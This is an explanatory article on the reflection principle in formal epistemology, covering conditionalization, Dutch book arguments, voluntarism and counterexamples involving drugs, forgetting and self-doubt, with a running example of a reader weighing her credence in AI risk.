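# The reflection principle and deferring to the beliefs one expects to hold after conversion

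## Degrees of belief and the rule of trusting one's future opinion

According to the reflection principle, a rational person's degree of belief in a claim should match the degree of belief she expects to hold later. Bas van Fraassen proposed and named the principle in his 1984 article "Belief and the Will". A woman who is sure that tomorrow's trial results will convince her a treatment works seems to have a good reason to believe it today. If she expects to be convinced only because a drug will make her credulous, she has no such reason. Much of the debate since van Fraassen's article concerns what separates these two cases. Religious, political and intellectual conversions are hard to classify because the convert expects to judge evidence in a new way as well as to gain new evidence.

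### Credence and conditionalization

A person's *credence* in a claim is her degree of belief in it, a number between 0 (she is certain the claim is false) and 1 (she is certain it is true). One way to interpret this number is through betting. In *Temporal coherence*, a set of lecture slides, the statistician Michael Goldstein treats P(B), a person's credence in B, as her fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if B occurs and nothing otherwise. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in rain would pay 40 pence for a ticket worth a pound if it rains, and would sell the ticket at the same price.

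A *conditional credence*, P(B | A), is a credence in B on the supposition that A. In betting terms, it is the fair price of a ticket on B that the seller refunds if A does not occur. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(A), if P(A) is not zero.

Take a patient who gives 40% credence to having a certain illness and is about to have a blood test. She pictures 100 people in exactly her position and expects them to divide like this:

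| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Not ill | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Of the 40 people who test positive, 28 are ill, so her credence that she is ill, given a positive test, is 70%. Given a negative test, it is 12 in 60, or 20%.

*Conditionalization* is a rule for how the patient should change the credences she holds today when her test result arrives. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, describes it as the rule that governs how to reallocate credence in the light of new evidence. If she learns only E, her new credence in A should be her old credence in A conditional on E. If she learns that her test was positive, she should therefore move to 70%. If she also learns that the laboratory mixed up half of that day's samples, she should no longer move to 70%, because she has learned more than the positive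 result.

People can fail to follow this rule, and some philosophers and statisticians doubt that they always should. Goldstein insists that the price a person sets now for the refundable ticket is not the same as the opinion she will form once she learns that A is true, since by then she may have noticed something she had overlooked. Troffaes and Goldstein (2013) point out in *A Note on the Temporal Sure Preference Principle* that the usual mathematics of probability does not force the two to agree. People cannot list in advance everything they might experience, and they can always reconsider information they already have.

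### Two forms of the principle

Van Fraassen's 1984 principle is a short formula:

P(A | p_t(A) = x) = x

Here P is a person's credence now, p_t is her credence at some later time t, and A is any claim. On the supposition that her credence in A will be 70% next month, her credence in A now should be 70%. The patient obeys the rule because she can reach 70% only through a positive test, and 70% of the people she pictures testing positive are ill.

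A person who obeys the reflection principle treats her later self as an expert. In the same way, if she trusts a weather forecaster completely and knows nothing relevant that the forecaster does not, her credence in rain, supposing that the forecaster's probability is x, will also be x. Van Fraassen credits the general idea of such an "expert function" to the philosopher and logician Haim Gaifman, whose paper "A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities" (Gaifman 2016) is a reprint of work from the 1980s.

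*Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) gives a looser form of the principle, the General Reflection Principle. A person's present opinion about an event must lie within the range of opinions she now thinks she may come to hold about it. One advantage is that this covers people without exact credences. Somebody may think rain is at least twice, but no more than three times, as likely as not. Her credence then lies between 2/3 and 3/4 but has no exact value, and she can still check whether her present opinion falls within the range of the opinions she foresees.

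His example is a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the six o'clock evening news and will revise the figure overnight for the eight o'clock morning news. Suppose an outsider studies the forecaster's manual and finds that, whatever data come in overnight, his procedures will bring the chance of rain below 20%. Something is wrong with his forecasting whether or not it rains. A listener deciding in the evening whether to pack an umbrella would normally take the evening forecast as the best available estimate of the morning one. She can't do that here, because the forecaster's own procedures guarantee that the morning figure will be lower.

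For a single event, the 1995 version is a good deal weaker than the 1984 one. The patient, who foresees ending at either 20% or 70%, could have any credence between the two and still satisfy it. But van Fraassen applies it to expectations as well as to probabilities. An expectation is the average of an uncertain quantity's possible values, each weighted by its probability. The 1984 formula then follows from the 1995 one for a person who has exact credences and always knows what they are.

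Let X be the proposition that her later credence in A will be exactly x. The derivation uses a quantity worth 1 − x if X and A are both true, −x if X is true and A is false, and zero if X is false. If her later credence is x, she will then calculate the quantity's expected value as x(1 − x) − (1 − x)x, which is zero. If she has any other credence, she will know that the quantity is worth zero. She will therefore value it at zero in every case, and since her valuation today must lie within the range of those she may come to hold, it must also be zero. This means that (1 − x)P(A and X) = xP(not-A and X), which rearranges to P(A and X) = xP(X). Dividing by P(X) gives P(A | X) = x, the formula of 1984.

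### Present credence as an average of later ones

A further consequence does most of the work when people reason about changing their minds. For somebody who is sure that she will have some exact credence in A at the later time, ordinary probability theory gives

P(A) = the sum, over every possible x, of P(A | p_t(A) = x) × P(p_t(A) = x).

The reflection principle lets her replace the first factor in each term with x. Her present credence then equals her expected later credence, which is the sum of her possible later credences, each multiplied by the chance that she will hold it.

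The patient has a 0.4 chance of moving to 70% and a 0.6 chance of moving to 20%. Her expected later credence is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40, which equals her current credence. She is certain to change her mind, since neither possible result leaves her at 40%, but she cannot expect her credence to rise or fall on average. If she kept her 40% credence but thought the chance of a positive result was 0.6, her expected later credence would be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50, ten points higher than her current one. The range test applied to the illness alone would not detect this problem, because 40% still lies between 20% and 70%, but comparing her current credence with the average would.

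Van Fraassen gives a more everyday example. He has just read a highly convincing article and is 98% sure that croissants are healthy, but he knows that he changes his mind about this sort of thing very often. If he allows for a good many other future credences, most of them must be below 98%, because there is so little room above it. Unless he thinks those lower credences very unlikely, his expected future credence is also below 98%, and his current credence breaks the rule. He replies that by then he may well have no exact credence on the matter, which seems reasonable for a question like this one.

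Goldstein published essentially the same argument for a rule equivalent to the averaging rule in 1983, before the principle had its name, and van Fraassen later acknowledged that he had not realized this when he wrote his article. Troffaes and Goldstein write the rule as E_0(X − E_t(X)) = 0, where X is any uncertain quantity (next week's rainfall, say), E_0 is a person's expectation of it now and E_t is her expectation of it at time t. If X is 1 when A is true and 0 when A is false, the equation becomes the rule about credences. Writers in the statistical tradition claim less for the rule than van Fraassen, who calls opinions that violate reflection incoherent. Troffaes and Goldstein recommend their starting point for particular problems, and would set it aside where a person expects her later judgement to be worse, as Dr Jekyll might before turning into Mr Hyde.

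### What conditionalization guarantees

Anyone who is sure that she will change her credences only by conditionalizing on what she learns obeys the principle automatically. Van Fraassen's proof takes a few lines. List the bodies of evidence that she might acquire by time t as E_1, E_2 and so on, so that exactly one of them will turn out to be the true one. Her later credence in A will be P(A | E_i) for whichever E_i that is. Probability theory requires that

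P(A) = P(A | E_1)P(E_1) + P(A | E_2)P(E_2) + …

and the right-hand side is a weighted average of the credences she may end up with. An average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. Van Fraassen found it "wonderfully remarkable and disturbing" that critics of reflection had not raised the same complaints against conditionalization long before, given that the one implies the other. He does not himself think that rationality requires people to conditionalize. He offers reflection as a weaker demand that could still bind those who change their opinions in other ways.

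The proof works only if the patient's evidence is *veridical*, meaning that what she takes herself to have learned is true. The weights P(E_i) are the chances that each body of evidence is true. They are also the chances of arriving at each later credence only if she comes to believe E_i exactly when E_i is true. Suppose she will misread the laboratory's letter as "positive" whatever is printed on it. She will then conditionalize correctly on "the test was positive" and arrive at 70% every time, although the chance of a positive test is only 0.4. Anyone who knew this would expect her credence to rise by thirty points for no good reason.

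### A reader who expects to be convinced

Now consider a reader who has come across the claim that advanced AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Call that claim AI risk. She gives it a credence of 5%. She is thinking of spending a year on the subject, and from what she knows of herself and of the literature she is sure that at the end of the year she will be at 50%. She also regards herself as a careful student, who will be moved by true evidence and by nothing else. She holds three things:

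1. Her credence in AI risk is 5%.
2. In a year it will certainly be 50%.
3. The change will come from conditionalizing on true evidence.

They cannot all be right. If the change will come from conditionalizing on true evidence, her present credence is the weighted average of the credences she might hold at the end of the year. If she is certain that she will finish at 50%, then all the evidence she thinks she might see leads to 50%, and so the average is 50% too. Her credence in AI risk must therefore already be 50% if it is consistent with her other beliefs, regardless of what she will read.

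Any two of the three claims are consistent without the third. She can keep the 5% and her trust in her own method by admitting that she might not reach 50%. For example, an 8% chance of finishing the year at 50% and a 92% chance of finishing at about 1% average to about 5%. If she keeps her certainty of reaching 50% and her trust in her method, she should be at 50% tonight. Or she can keep the 5% and the certainty, and conclude that something other than conditionalizing on true evidence will change her belief.

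That last option covers many cases. Her friends on the course might wear her down, or she might mistake a one-sided reading list for a fair sample. But she might also think harder about facts she already has, which is the kind of change Troffaes and Goldstein have in mind when they say that people are free to reflect further. It isn't obvious that this would excuse her from changing her degree of belief now. Their version of the averaging rule doesn't assume conditionalization, and if she trusts her later judgement more than her present one, she has as much reason as before to move towards 50%.

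The reflection principle rules out holding a credence of 5% while being certain that it will later be 50%. But the reader cannot work out from the principle alone which of the two to give up, or whether the principle should apply to the change she foresees. Van Fraassen treats a violation as a symptom of a deeper defect, namely that the person cannot see herself as following a rational policy for changing her opinions. He advised the weather forecaster to revise the overnight procedures rather than lower the evening forecast. The equivalent advice to the reader would be to change how she plans to study. If the forecaster's procedures had been sound, however, he should have corrected the evening forecast, and by the same reasoning the reader should raise her 5% now if her way of studying is sound. To choose between these repairs, she needs to know what would persuade her during that year.

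## Arguments for trusting one's future opinion

The reader who is at 5% and certain of reaching 50% could also drop the reflection principle. So far the only reason to keep it is that people who are sure of conditionalizing on true evidence obey it anyway. Van Fraassen originally argued, in 1984, that a bookmaker can take money from anyone who breaks the principle, without knowing anything that person doesn't know.

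### The Dutch book

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that a person's own credences rate as fair but that together guarantee her a loss. Against the reader, a bookmaker needs only two trades. At 5%, she thinks 5p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if AI risk is true, so she is willing to sell him one today. In a year, at 50%, she will think 50p a fair price and will buy the ticket back. She loses 45p whether or not the claim is true, and she could have worked this out before she sold the ticket. (How anyone would collect on it is another matter.)

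The reader is certain of her later credence, but the argument also covers people who merely think a later credence possible. Van Fraassen's example is a horse race. A bettor gives a 0.4 chance to having, tomorrow, a credence of 1/3 that a certain horse will win. Supposing that she does have it, her credence today that the horse will win is only 1/4, where the reflection principle requires 1/3. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, gives a general recipe for three bets that exploit such a gap. For a stake of £60, they are:

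- **Bet 1, today.** She sells the bookmaker a ticket for £15 that pays £60 if the horse wins. She refunds the £15 if her credence tomorrow is anything other than 1/3.
- **Bet 2, today.** She pays £2 for a ticket that pays £5 if her credence tomorrow is 1/3.
- **Bet 3, tomorrow, and only if her credence is then 1/3.** She pays £20 for a ticket that pays £60 if the horse wins.

She regards each price as fair when she agrees to it, since £15 is a quarter of £60, £2 is 0.4 of £5, and £20 is a third of £60. Her gains and losses are as follows:

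| | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence is 1/3, horse wins | −£45 | +£3 | +£40 | −£2 |
| Credence is 1/3, horse loses | +£15 | +£3 | −£20 | −£2 |
| Credence is not 1/3 | £0 | −£2 | no bet | −£2 |

If her credence is 1/3, she has sold a ticket for £15 and bought it back for £20. The £3 she wins on Bet 2 reduces that £5 loss to £2. If her credence is anything else, she loses the £2 she paid for Bet 2.

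In general, let r be the later credence, d the probability she now assigns to reaching it, and n her present credence in the claim conditional on reaching r. Her loss is d(r − n) times the stake, here 0.4 × (1/3 − 1/4), or 1/30. If n were greater than r, the bookmaker would take the other side of each bet. The method requires only that n has a definite value, that she will still have some credence in the claim tomorrow, and that d is greater than zero.

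Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher object that a bettor will foresee the loss and refuse the opening bets. Brian Skyrms answered them in 1993, and Briggs finds his reply compelling. Foresight doesn't protect her from a bookmaker who will offer Bet 3 tomorrow whether or not she has taken the other two. As she sees it today, there is a 0.4 chance that she will pay £20 for a ticket worth £15, an expected loss of £2 that refusing Bets 1 and 2 would not prevent. She considers those two bets fair, so if the bookmaker adds a penny to make them attractive, she should accept them, and then her loss is certain again.

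A different escape, in which she takes the opening bets and refuses the last one, conflicts with the hypothesis that she will think £20 a fair price tomorrow. Van Fraassen discusses this escape using the example of a boy who trades blocks for marbles and knows that in a year he will value them in the opposite ratio. He will give up three marbles for one block now, and nine blocks in a year to get the three marbles back. If he is going to refuse the second trade, he won't value marbles as the story says he will.

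David Christensen objected in 1991 that the loss does not prove irrationality. Somebody who believes a claim and its negation at the same time has inconsistent beliefs, but Christensen sees nothing wrong with somebody who believes it on Monday and denies it on Tuesday, because she has changed her mind. He compares her to two people who disagree. If one stranger will sell a ticket on the horse for £15 and another will pay £20 for it, a bookmaker can make £5 by trading with both, even though neither stranger has been irrational.

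Briggs replies that a person can't reason or plan unless her earlier and later opinions fit together better than those of two strangers. She is free to change her mind, but she should not adopt a rule for changing it that already looks senseless to her. Christensen's position also threatens the standard Dutch book argument for conditionalization, which uses the same three bets. With "she learns E" in place of "her credence tomorrow is 1/3", the bets work against a bettor whose credence that the horse will win, given E, is 1/4 but who will move to 1/3 when she learns E. Hedden reports in *Time-Slice Rationality* that Christensen accepts this consequence, taking the counterexamples to reflection as grounds for doubting the argument for conditionalization too.

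### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs wants to keep the argument for conditionalization and give up the one for reflection, and so needs a relevant difference between two nearly identical sets of bets. Briggs proposes the difference between incoherence and *self-doubt*, the suspicion that one's own beliefs are or will be incoherent. Believing both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent, but believing that one holds both beliefs is not, because people do hold contradictory beliefs and may have good evidence that they do. A self-doubting person must still be wrong about something, because either she is mistaken about what she believes or she does hold both beliefs and one of them is false.

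Briggs distinguishes the two conditions by adapting the philosopher G. E. Moore's remark that he could always make sense of supposing that one of his beliefs was false. Anyone can suppose that she believes both that it is raining and that it is not raining, even though she cannot coherently suppose that both are true.

The betting test uses the bets that a person's actual credences approve. She is incoherent if she would lose on these bets in every possible situation, including those in which she has different credences and would have refused them. If she is sure to lose in the situations where her credences would approve the bets, but could gain in others, the bets reveal only self-doubt.

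Self-doubt can lose someone money even when all the bets happen at once. Suppose someone has credences of 30% in rain tomorrow, 20% in snow, and 60% in one or the other, and is sure it won't do both. She buys a ticket for 60p that pays £1 if it rains or snows, and sells £1 tickets on rain for 30p and on snow for 20p. She loses 10p whatever the weather and whatever anyone believes, so her credences are incoherent.

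Suppose someone has credences of 30%, 20% and 50%, which are as they should be, but gives a 20% credence to their being out by ten points in the way just described. She therefore pays 2p for a ticket that pays 10p if they are out, and agrees to trade the three weather tickets at her own prices on the same condition. Because her credences are as they should be, she loses 2p. Had they been out, she would have gained 8p on the first ticket and lost 10p on the weather tickets, again losing 2p overall. But if we keep her actual prices and suppose that her credences are out, she breaks even on the weather tickets and is 8p ahead. She therefore passes Briggs's test for coherence although she is bound to lose. Christensen's distinction between bets at one time and bets at several times doesn't capture this difference.

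The horse-race bettor passes the test in a similar way. If she takes Bets 1 and 2 and her credence the next day is 1/2, she has lost £2. If her credence had instead been 1/3 and the horse had lost, the same bets would have won her £15 on the first and £3 on the second. She would also have wanted Bet 3 in that situation, but only the bets she makes given her actual credences count in the test. Since she could have gained, Briggs concludes that breaking the reflection principle is a form of self-doubt.

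For conditionalization, Briggs adds an assumption borrowed from David Lewis, that the bettor has no chance of being mistaken about her evidence. If she learns E, the test covers only situations in which E is true, and she loses in all of them. The contrast with the reflection principle depends on this restriction. If the test also covered situations in which E is false, Bet 1 would be off in those situations, and a win for the horse would earn her £40 on Bet 3 and lose her £2 on Bet 2. She would then pass the test, as the person who breaks the reflection principle does. Briggs therefore needs a reason for holding a person's evidence fixed while allowing her later credence to vary. Hedden cites a 2012 paper by Mahtani as a rebuttal of Briggs's diagnosis.

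The central idea does not depend on the test, though. A person violates conditionalization by actually failing to conditionalize, but she can violate reflection merely by thinking that she might fail. If she has good evidence that her judgement will slip, she would be mistaken not to think so. The bets against the reader who expects to go from 5% to 50% would still cost her money, but they may show only that she distrusts the year of study ahead of her. If she is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence, however, she cannot appeal to such distrust, and a restricted principle that Briggs calls Qualified Reflection still requires her credence to be 50% now.

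### The derivation from conditionalization

Another argument, which does not involve betting, supports the reflection principle with the proof that a person's present credence always lies within the range of credences she could reach by conditionalizing. Van Fraassen credits Maher with the point that any argument for conditionalization is therefore also an argument for reflection.

Van Fraassen relied on that point and also offered reflection as a more lenient alternative to conditionalization. In *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, Weisberg (2007) argues that the proof supports neither move, because neither principle entails the other.

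As Briggs summarizes the objection, the proof confuses the opinions that a person might actually reach with those that she thinks she might reach. The evidence she could acquire and the rule she will in fact follow determine the opinions she might actually reach, but the reflection principle concerns the opinions she foresees. Van Fraassen's own statement of the principle ends with the words "as far as my present opinion is concerned".

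The patient in the earlier example has a 40% credence that she is ill, and conditionalizing would take her to 70% after a positive blood test or 20% after a negative one. She could conditionalize perfectly and still break the reflection principle if she believed she was a hypochondriac and expected to end up above 80% whatever the result, because her present 40% would be outside the range of opinions she foresees. Another patient could obey the principle beforehand by expecting to go to 70% or 20%, as she should, but then fail to conditionalize because she panics at a positive result and goes to 95%.

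To rule out such cases, the patient must be certain that she will conditionalize. She must also know her own credences, including the conditional ones, since otherwise she can't tell that a later credence of 70% would mean that the test had been positive. Weisberg agrees that such assumptions can connect conditionalization and reflection, but he thinks they credit people with an implausible degree of insight into their own minds. He concludes that the two look like quite independent norms.

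Someone who doubts her future judgement can't use the proof to find out whether to trust the opinions she will hold after a year of study, because the proof applies only if she is already certain that she will have handled the evidence correctly.

She would also have to be certain that the evidence is true. Rescorla has pointed out that the standard arguments for conditionalization assume that whatever a person becomes certain of is true, and has offered an improved Dutch book argument in response. He and van Fraassen then discussed reflection in *Noûs* in 2023. Rescorla's paper there compares van Fraassen's Dutch book for reflection with the one for conditionalization. It examines how the two principles are connected under a weaker notion of a sure loss, and for people who may not know their own credences perfectly. Such knowledge matters for the horse-race bets because Bet 2 pays out on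 the bettor's own credence. If she isn't sure what that credence is, she can't tell whether she has won.

In *Reflection and conditionalization*, his comments on Rescorla's paper, van Fraassen (2023) defends principles that Rescorla rejects. He treats coherence among a person's credences at any one time, and the demands on her policy for updating them, as practical requirements on anyone engaged in inquiry. He finds Rescorla's results valuable but places them on the border between formal epistemology and theories of cognition. So they disagree partly about how closely a rule for ideal inquirers must fit the people who use it.

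### Stating a credence as making a commitment

By 1995 van Fraassen had stopped relying on Dutch book arguments. They depend on a theory of decision that he thought might be too simple, and he did not want its problems to affect rules about opinion. He argued instead from the weather forecaster of the previous section, who gives a figure of 50% in the evening even though his overnight procedures always lower it to below 20%.

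Van Fraassen shows the fault in this kind of forecasting without using a bet. He imagines a cruder forecaster who announces "rain" when the probability is above 2/3, "no rain" when it is below 1/3, and "some chance of rain" otherwise. Suppose that on a hundred days he announced rain in the evening and his procedures then required him to say "some chance of rain" the next morning. If it rained on more than two-thirds of those days, his morning announcements were too cautious. If it rained on two-thirds or fewer, at least a third of his evening announcements were false. He could have known before seeing any weather that either his morning or his evening announcements would turn out badly.

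The argument does not require probabilities. Suppose a man keeps a list of the possibilities he hasn't ruled out, with rules for crossing them off as he makes observations. Suppose also that the rules will have him cross off one particular possibility after five observations, whatever he observes. If that possibility is the true one, his opinion is true today and will certainly become false. He must either admit that he never took the possibility seriously or change the rules. A reading plan that would make the reader cross off "AI risk is false" no matter what she read would have the same defect.

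A forecaster has a professional duty to keep his procedures in order, and van Fraassen thinks everyone who forms opinions has a similar responsibility. He illustrates this with the person in charge of a department's cookie fund. If someone asks this person whether he will pocket some of the money, he says no, and is probably offended, instead of estimating a probability from his record.

This argument rests on a view that van Fraassen calls *voluntarism*. Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on reflection*, contrast it with *descriptivism*, on which a person who states her credence is merely describing herself, as she might state her height. According to voluntarism, she is making a commitment. Van Fraassen imagines a man who proposes marriage and is told that the woman fully intends to marry him, and that 78% of such intentions lead to marriage when nothing beyond the person's control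 intervenes. He may believe all of this and still feel that she hasn't answered him. Similarly, a voluntarist will see a problem with a person who says that her credence is 5% and that she will let it drift up to 50% for no good reason, because she is committing herself to managing her opinions while saying that she won't.

Van Fraassen describes a scientist who rejects materialism. Her team has established that belief in materialism results from a dietary deficiency, and she learns that her diet will have that deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks her first response should be to resolve that, having been warned, she will change her mind only for good reasons, even though it seems that she should predict her own conversion. She may feel a growing sympathy for materialism without treating it as her considered opinion. People who predict rain from the pain in their chilblains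 make a similar adjustment when the condition worsens, requiring more pain before they expect rain. If the deficiency destroyed even her ability to correct for it, van Fraassen would say that what she came out with was no longer her opinion.

Van Fraassen connects this commitment with *Moore's paradox*, which concerns statements such as "It will rain tomorrow, and I do not believe that it will rain tomorrow". This statement can be true, since it is true of everyone who wrongly fails to expect rain, but nobody can coherently believe it of herself. He concludes that a person can be incoherent without believing something that could not be true. A person who believed the statement would have failed at the task of forming opinions.

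The paradox also has a version for credences. Suppose that someone is 80% confident in the conjunction "it will rain, and my present credence in rain is 30%". If the reflection principle holds for her present credences, her credence in the conjunction equals 30% of her credence that her credence in rain is 30%, so it can't exceed 30%. The full principle imposes the same requirement with a later credence in place of the present one.

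But Moore's paradox is hard to extend from present to future opinion. Van Fraassen acknowledges that it concerns only current opinion, and anyone with a poor memory might say, "It will rain tomorrow, and by next year I won't believe that it did." A commitment to one's later opinions is supposed to connect the two cases, so the analogy is only as strong as voluntarism. Briggs draws the opposite lesson from the paradox. Since one can suppose without contradiction that it will rain and that one doesn't believe it, Briggs concludes that the pair is not incoherent. The two largely agree about what is odd in such a state of mind but differ over whether to call it incoherence. Van Fraassen suggests that defenders and critics of reflection might likewise disagree only over the label "rational".

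Kvanvig (1994), another critic of voluntarism, argues in *A critique of van Fraassen's voluntaristic epistemology* that it faces a fatal dilemma because reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that further information can undermine a conclusion that was reasonable without it. A simpler worry is that making a commitment does not guarantee keeping it. If a smoker who sincerely promises to quit is asked to bet on whether she will, she ought to consider what happened to her earlier promises. The reader's resolution to study carefully likewise leaves open how careful she will be. Van Fraassen concedes that a person may expect to be able to manage her opinions rationally and also expect to give in to the temptation not to, just as she may expect to cheat on her taxes while thinking it wrong. He regards such lapses as human and often forgivable, but still classes them as failures of rationality.

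### The later self as one expert among many

Hedden thinks there is something right in the reflection principle, but he denies that a person has any special tie to her own later opinions. If your blood test results are in an envelope on your desk, and someone tells you that you will be optimistic about your health once you have opened it, you should be optimistic already. He explains this by the fact that you will know more once you have read the results. For the same reason, you should expect rain if a weather forecaster with more data and more skill expects it.

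He calls his general position *Time-Slice Rationality*, where a "time-slice" is a person at one moment. On this view, what she ought to believe at that moment does not depend directly on what she believes at other times, and information about her own past or future opinions counts in the same way as information about other people's. The reflection principle seems too narrow to him, even with exceptions for a later self who will be irrational or will have lost evidence, because it covers future beliefs but not past ones. For example, if you know that ten years ago you believed you were eating cereal, you have every reason to defer to that earlier belief.

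Hedden's main argument comes from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine in New York scans a woman's body and destroys it, and at that moment one exact duplicate of her appears in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she is either of them. Before she enters the machine, somebody tells her what each duplicate will come to think about quantum mechanics, and she has to decide how far this should influence her own view. Hedden says it would be bizarre if she first had to work out whether she would survive as one of them. She only needs to know what evidence the duplicates will have. Yet she couldn't apply a principle of deferring only to her own future self without first settling the irrelevant question of whether she survives.

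The Dutch book doesn't persuade Hedden either, because he sees it as a Prisoner's Dilemma between two time-slices. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two people does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if neither had. Suppose the horse-race bettor gets an extra penny for accepting the opening bets and another for accepting Bet 3, and that her credence tomorrow does turn out to be 1/3. Today's self does better, by her own estimate, to accept the opening bets whatever tomorrow's self does, and tomorrow's self does better to accept Bet 3 whatever happened the day before, but together they lose nearly £2. We don't normally conclude from a Prisoner's Dilemma that either prisoner is irrational. Hedden thinks anyone who draws that conclusion about the bettor has assumed that one person's time-slices must cooperate in a way that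 two strangers need not.

The natural reply is that people who keep changing their minds seem irrational. Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who accepts four interpretations of quantum mechanics in turn over a single day without gaining any new evidence. A conference at which different physicists hold the same four views seems reasonable. The contrast seems to show that a person must agree with herself over time in a way that she need not agree with others. Hedden answers that the cases differ because the physicists at the conference have different evidence, whereas Frank has the same evidence all day. He argues that physicists with identical evidence would have to agree as well.

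That answer commits him to the view that a body of evidence never makes more than one opinion reasonable. People who think it sometimes does can't explain Frank's irrationality this way, since each of his opinions might be reasonable at the time he holds it. They will need a rule that connects a person's opinions at different times, which is what Briggs's remarks about planning were meant to support. Hedden expects to do without such a rule, because people who believe what their evidence supports at each moment will have fairly stable opinions anyway.

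On Hedden's view, the 50% credence the reader expects to hold after her year of study matters only as the opinion of someone who will have read a great deal and may or may not have reasoned well about it. The fact that it will be her own opinion gives it no authority. If a stranger with her background and habits of mind read the same books last year and ended up at 50%, his opinion should carry as much weight with her as the one she expects to hold, and she can ask him today what changed his mind.

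## Drugs, forgetting and corrupting influences

The stranger's opinion is worth having only if he formed it in a way that tends to lead people to the truth, and the same is true of the opinion the reader expects to hold later. Critics of the reflection principle have described many unreliable ways of forming an opinion. Van Fraassen quotes David Christensen's remark that obeying the principle in some of these cases would be "downright stupid".

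### Confidence that would arise anyway

In an example Christensen published in 1991, the drug LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose a woman is certain that she will take LSQ this afternoon, and therefore that her credence in being able to fly will be 0.99 this evening. As Briggs explains, the reflection principle then requires her credence to be 0.99 now. But LSQ would make her equally confident whether or not she could fly, so her future confidence is no evidence either way, and she should not change her current credence.

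The same problem arises for people who never take drugs. Briggs points out that the examples only require someone to think her judgement might lapse, even if it never does. Someone might think there is one chance in a thousand that a prankster will put LSQ in her coffee. If she supposes that she will be 99% confident tonight that she can fly, the prankster is a much likelier explanation than her having learned that she really can. On that supposition, her credence that she can fly should stay close to zero, but the principle sets it at 0.99.

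In *Diachronic Rationality* (1992), Maher uses alcohol instead of an invented drug. A man is sure that he will have ten drinks tonight and that they will leave him sure he can drive home safely. If he obeyed the principle, he would be sure this afternoon that he can drive safely after ten drinks, and see no reason to leave the car at home. Unlike LSQ, which has no effect on anyone's ability to fly, ten drinks make the man a worse driver as well as a confident one, so the cause of his belief is itself a reason to think the belief false. Maher concludes that rationality does not require obeying the principle.

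A much older case comes from the *Odyssey*. The Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths, and Ulysses, who wants to hear it, first has his crew tie him to the mast. Van Fraassen supplies the beliefs that Homer leaves out. Ulysses now thinks that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous, but he expects to think, while he listens, that it would lead to peace and happiness. He also now cares more about staying alive than about the song, and expects the reverse to be true then. If he deferred to the opinion he expects to hold, he would head for the rocks straight away. Van Fraassen accepts that if Ulysses is rational and violates the principle, then the principle is wrong.

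### Opinions with less behind them

Forgetting causes a different problem, because the later opinion can be sensible. In William Talbott's 1991 example, as Briggs tells it, a woman is eating spaghetti. She expects to forget this dinner but to remember that she has spaghetti on about one night in ten, so her later credence that she ate it tonight will be 0.1. If she followed the reflection principle, she would have to be 90% confident that she isn't eating spaghetti, even though she can see that she is.

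Frank Arntzenius's 2003 example produces a similar drop in confidence without any forgetting. Monks are taking a traveller to Shangri-La and toss a fair coin to choose the route. If it lands heads, he will go through the mountains and keep his memories of them. If it lands tails, he will go by sea, and when he arrives the monks will replace his memories of the voyage with memories of the mountains. The coin lands heads, and on the mountain path he is certain where he is. But once he arrives, he will no longer be able to tell which way he came, because he would remember the mountains just as well if he had come by sea. His confidence that he came through the mountains will therefore drop to 50%. Under the principle, he should be only 50% confident that he is in the mountains even while he is walking through them.

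Before the toss, his credence that he would go through the mountains was 50%, the same as it will be when he arrives. His credence on the road differs from both and is the best of the three.

His loss of certainty also violates conditionalization, which never lowers a credence of 1. Arntzenius used a series of examples to argue that both rules have limits, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004) replied in *Stopping to Reflect*. According to *Diachronic Dutch Books*, the typical counterexample to reflection involves a person who suspects that she may fail to conditionalize. That description fits both the woman with the spaghetti and the woman on LSQ, but their later opinions are not equally bad.

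The cases differ in whether a friend who knows nothing about the matter should adopt the later opinion. A friend who wasn't at the dinner would do well to adopt the 10%, because about one in ten of the forgotten dinners to which the woman gives that figure will have been spaghetti. She would end up at 10% whatever she ate tonight, just as the woman on LSQ would end up at 99% whether or not she could fly. The 10% is still a good estimate for anyone who lacks the information the first woman has now, and she should ignore it only because she has that information. But nobody, however ignorant, should adopt the opinion of the woman on LSQ or get into the drinker's car because he is confident.

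The sensible precautions differ too. The woman can guard against forgetting by writing "spaghetti" in her diary, and if she finds the entry next year, she should believe it. Spohn (2023) has proposed a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse, to complement van Fraassen's forward-looking one. A diary is less useful against LSQ, because a woman who is 99% sure she can fly may decide that her earlier self was too timid. Ulysses needs other people to keep him tied up, and the drinker needs someone else to keep the car keys.

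### The small-town scientist

Luc Bovens's 1995 example, retold by Briggs, is harder to classify. A scientist at a small-town university believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She also knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their supposed discoveries after three months, and that they are right to, so she suspects her credence will soon fall to 1%. According to the reflection principle, the more likely she thinks this is, the lower her credence should be today. But it seems that expecting evidence against a hypothesis is different from having it, and that she should stand by her work until the evidence arrives.

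Briggs thinks the scientist should lower her credence now. She expects to learn something true and respond to it correctly, so her case is unlike those involving drugs or forgetting. She also already has some evidence against her hypothesis in the record of other scientists in her position. Suppose that four out of five such discoveries collapse, lowering the discoverer's credence to 1%, and that the rest hold up, raising it to 95%. If she has no reason to think herself an exception, she should lower her credence from 90% to just under 20% (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.95), even though she hasn't yet seen a refutation.

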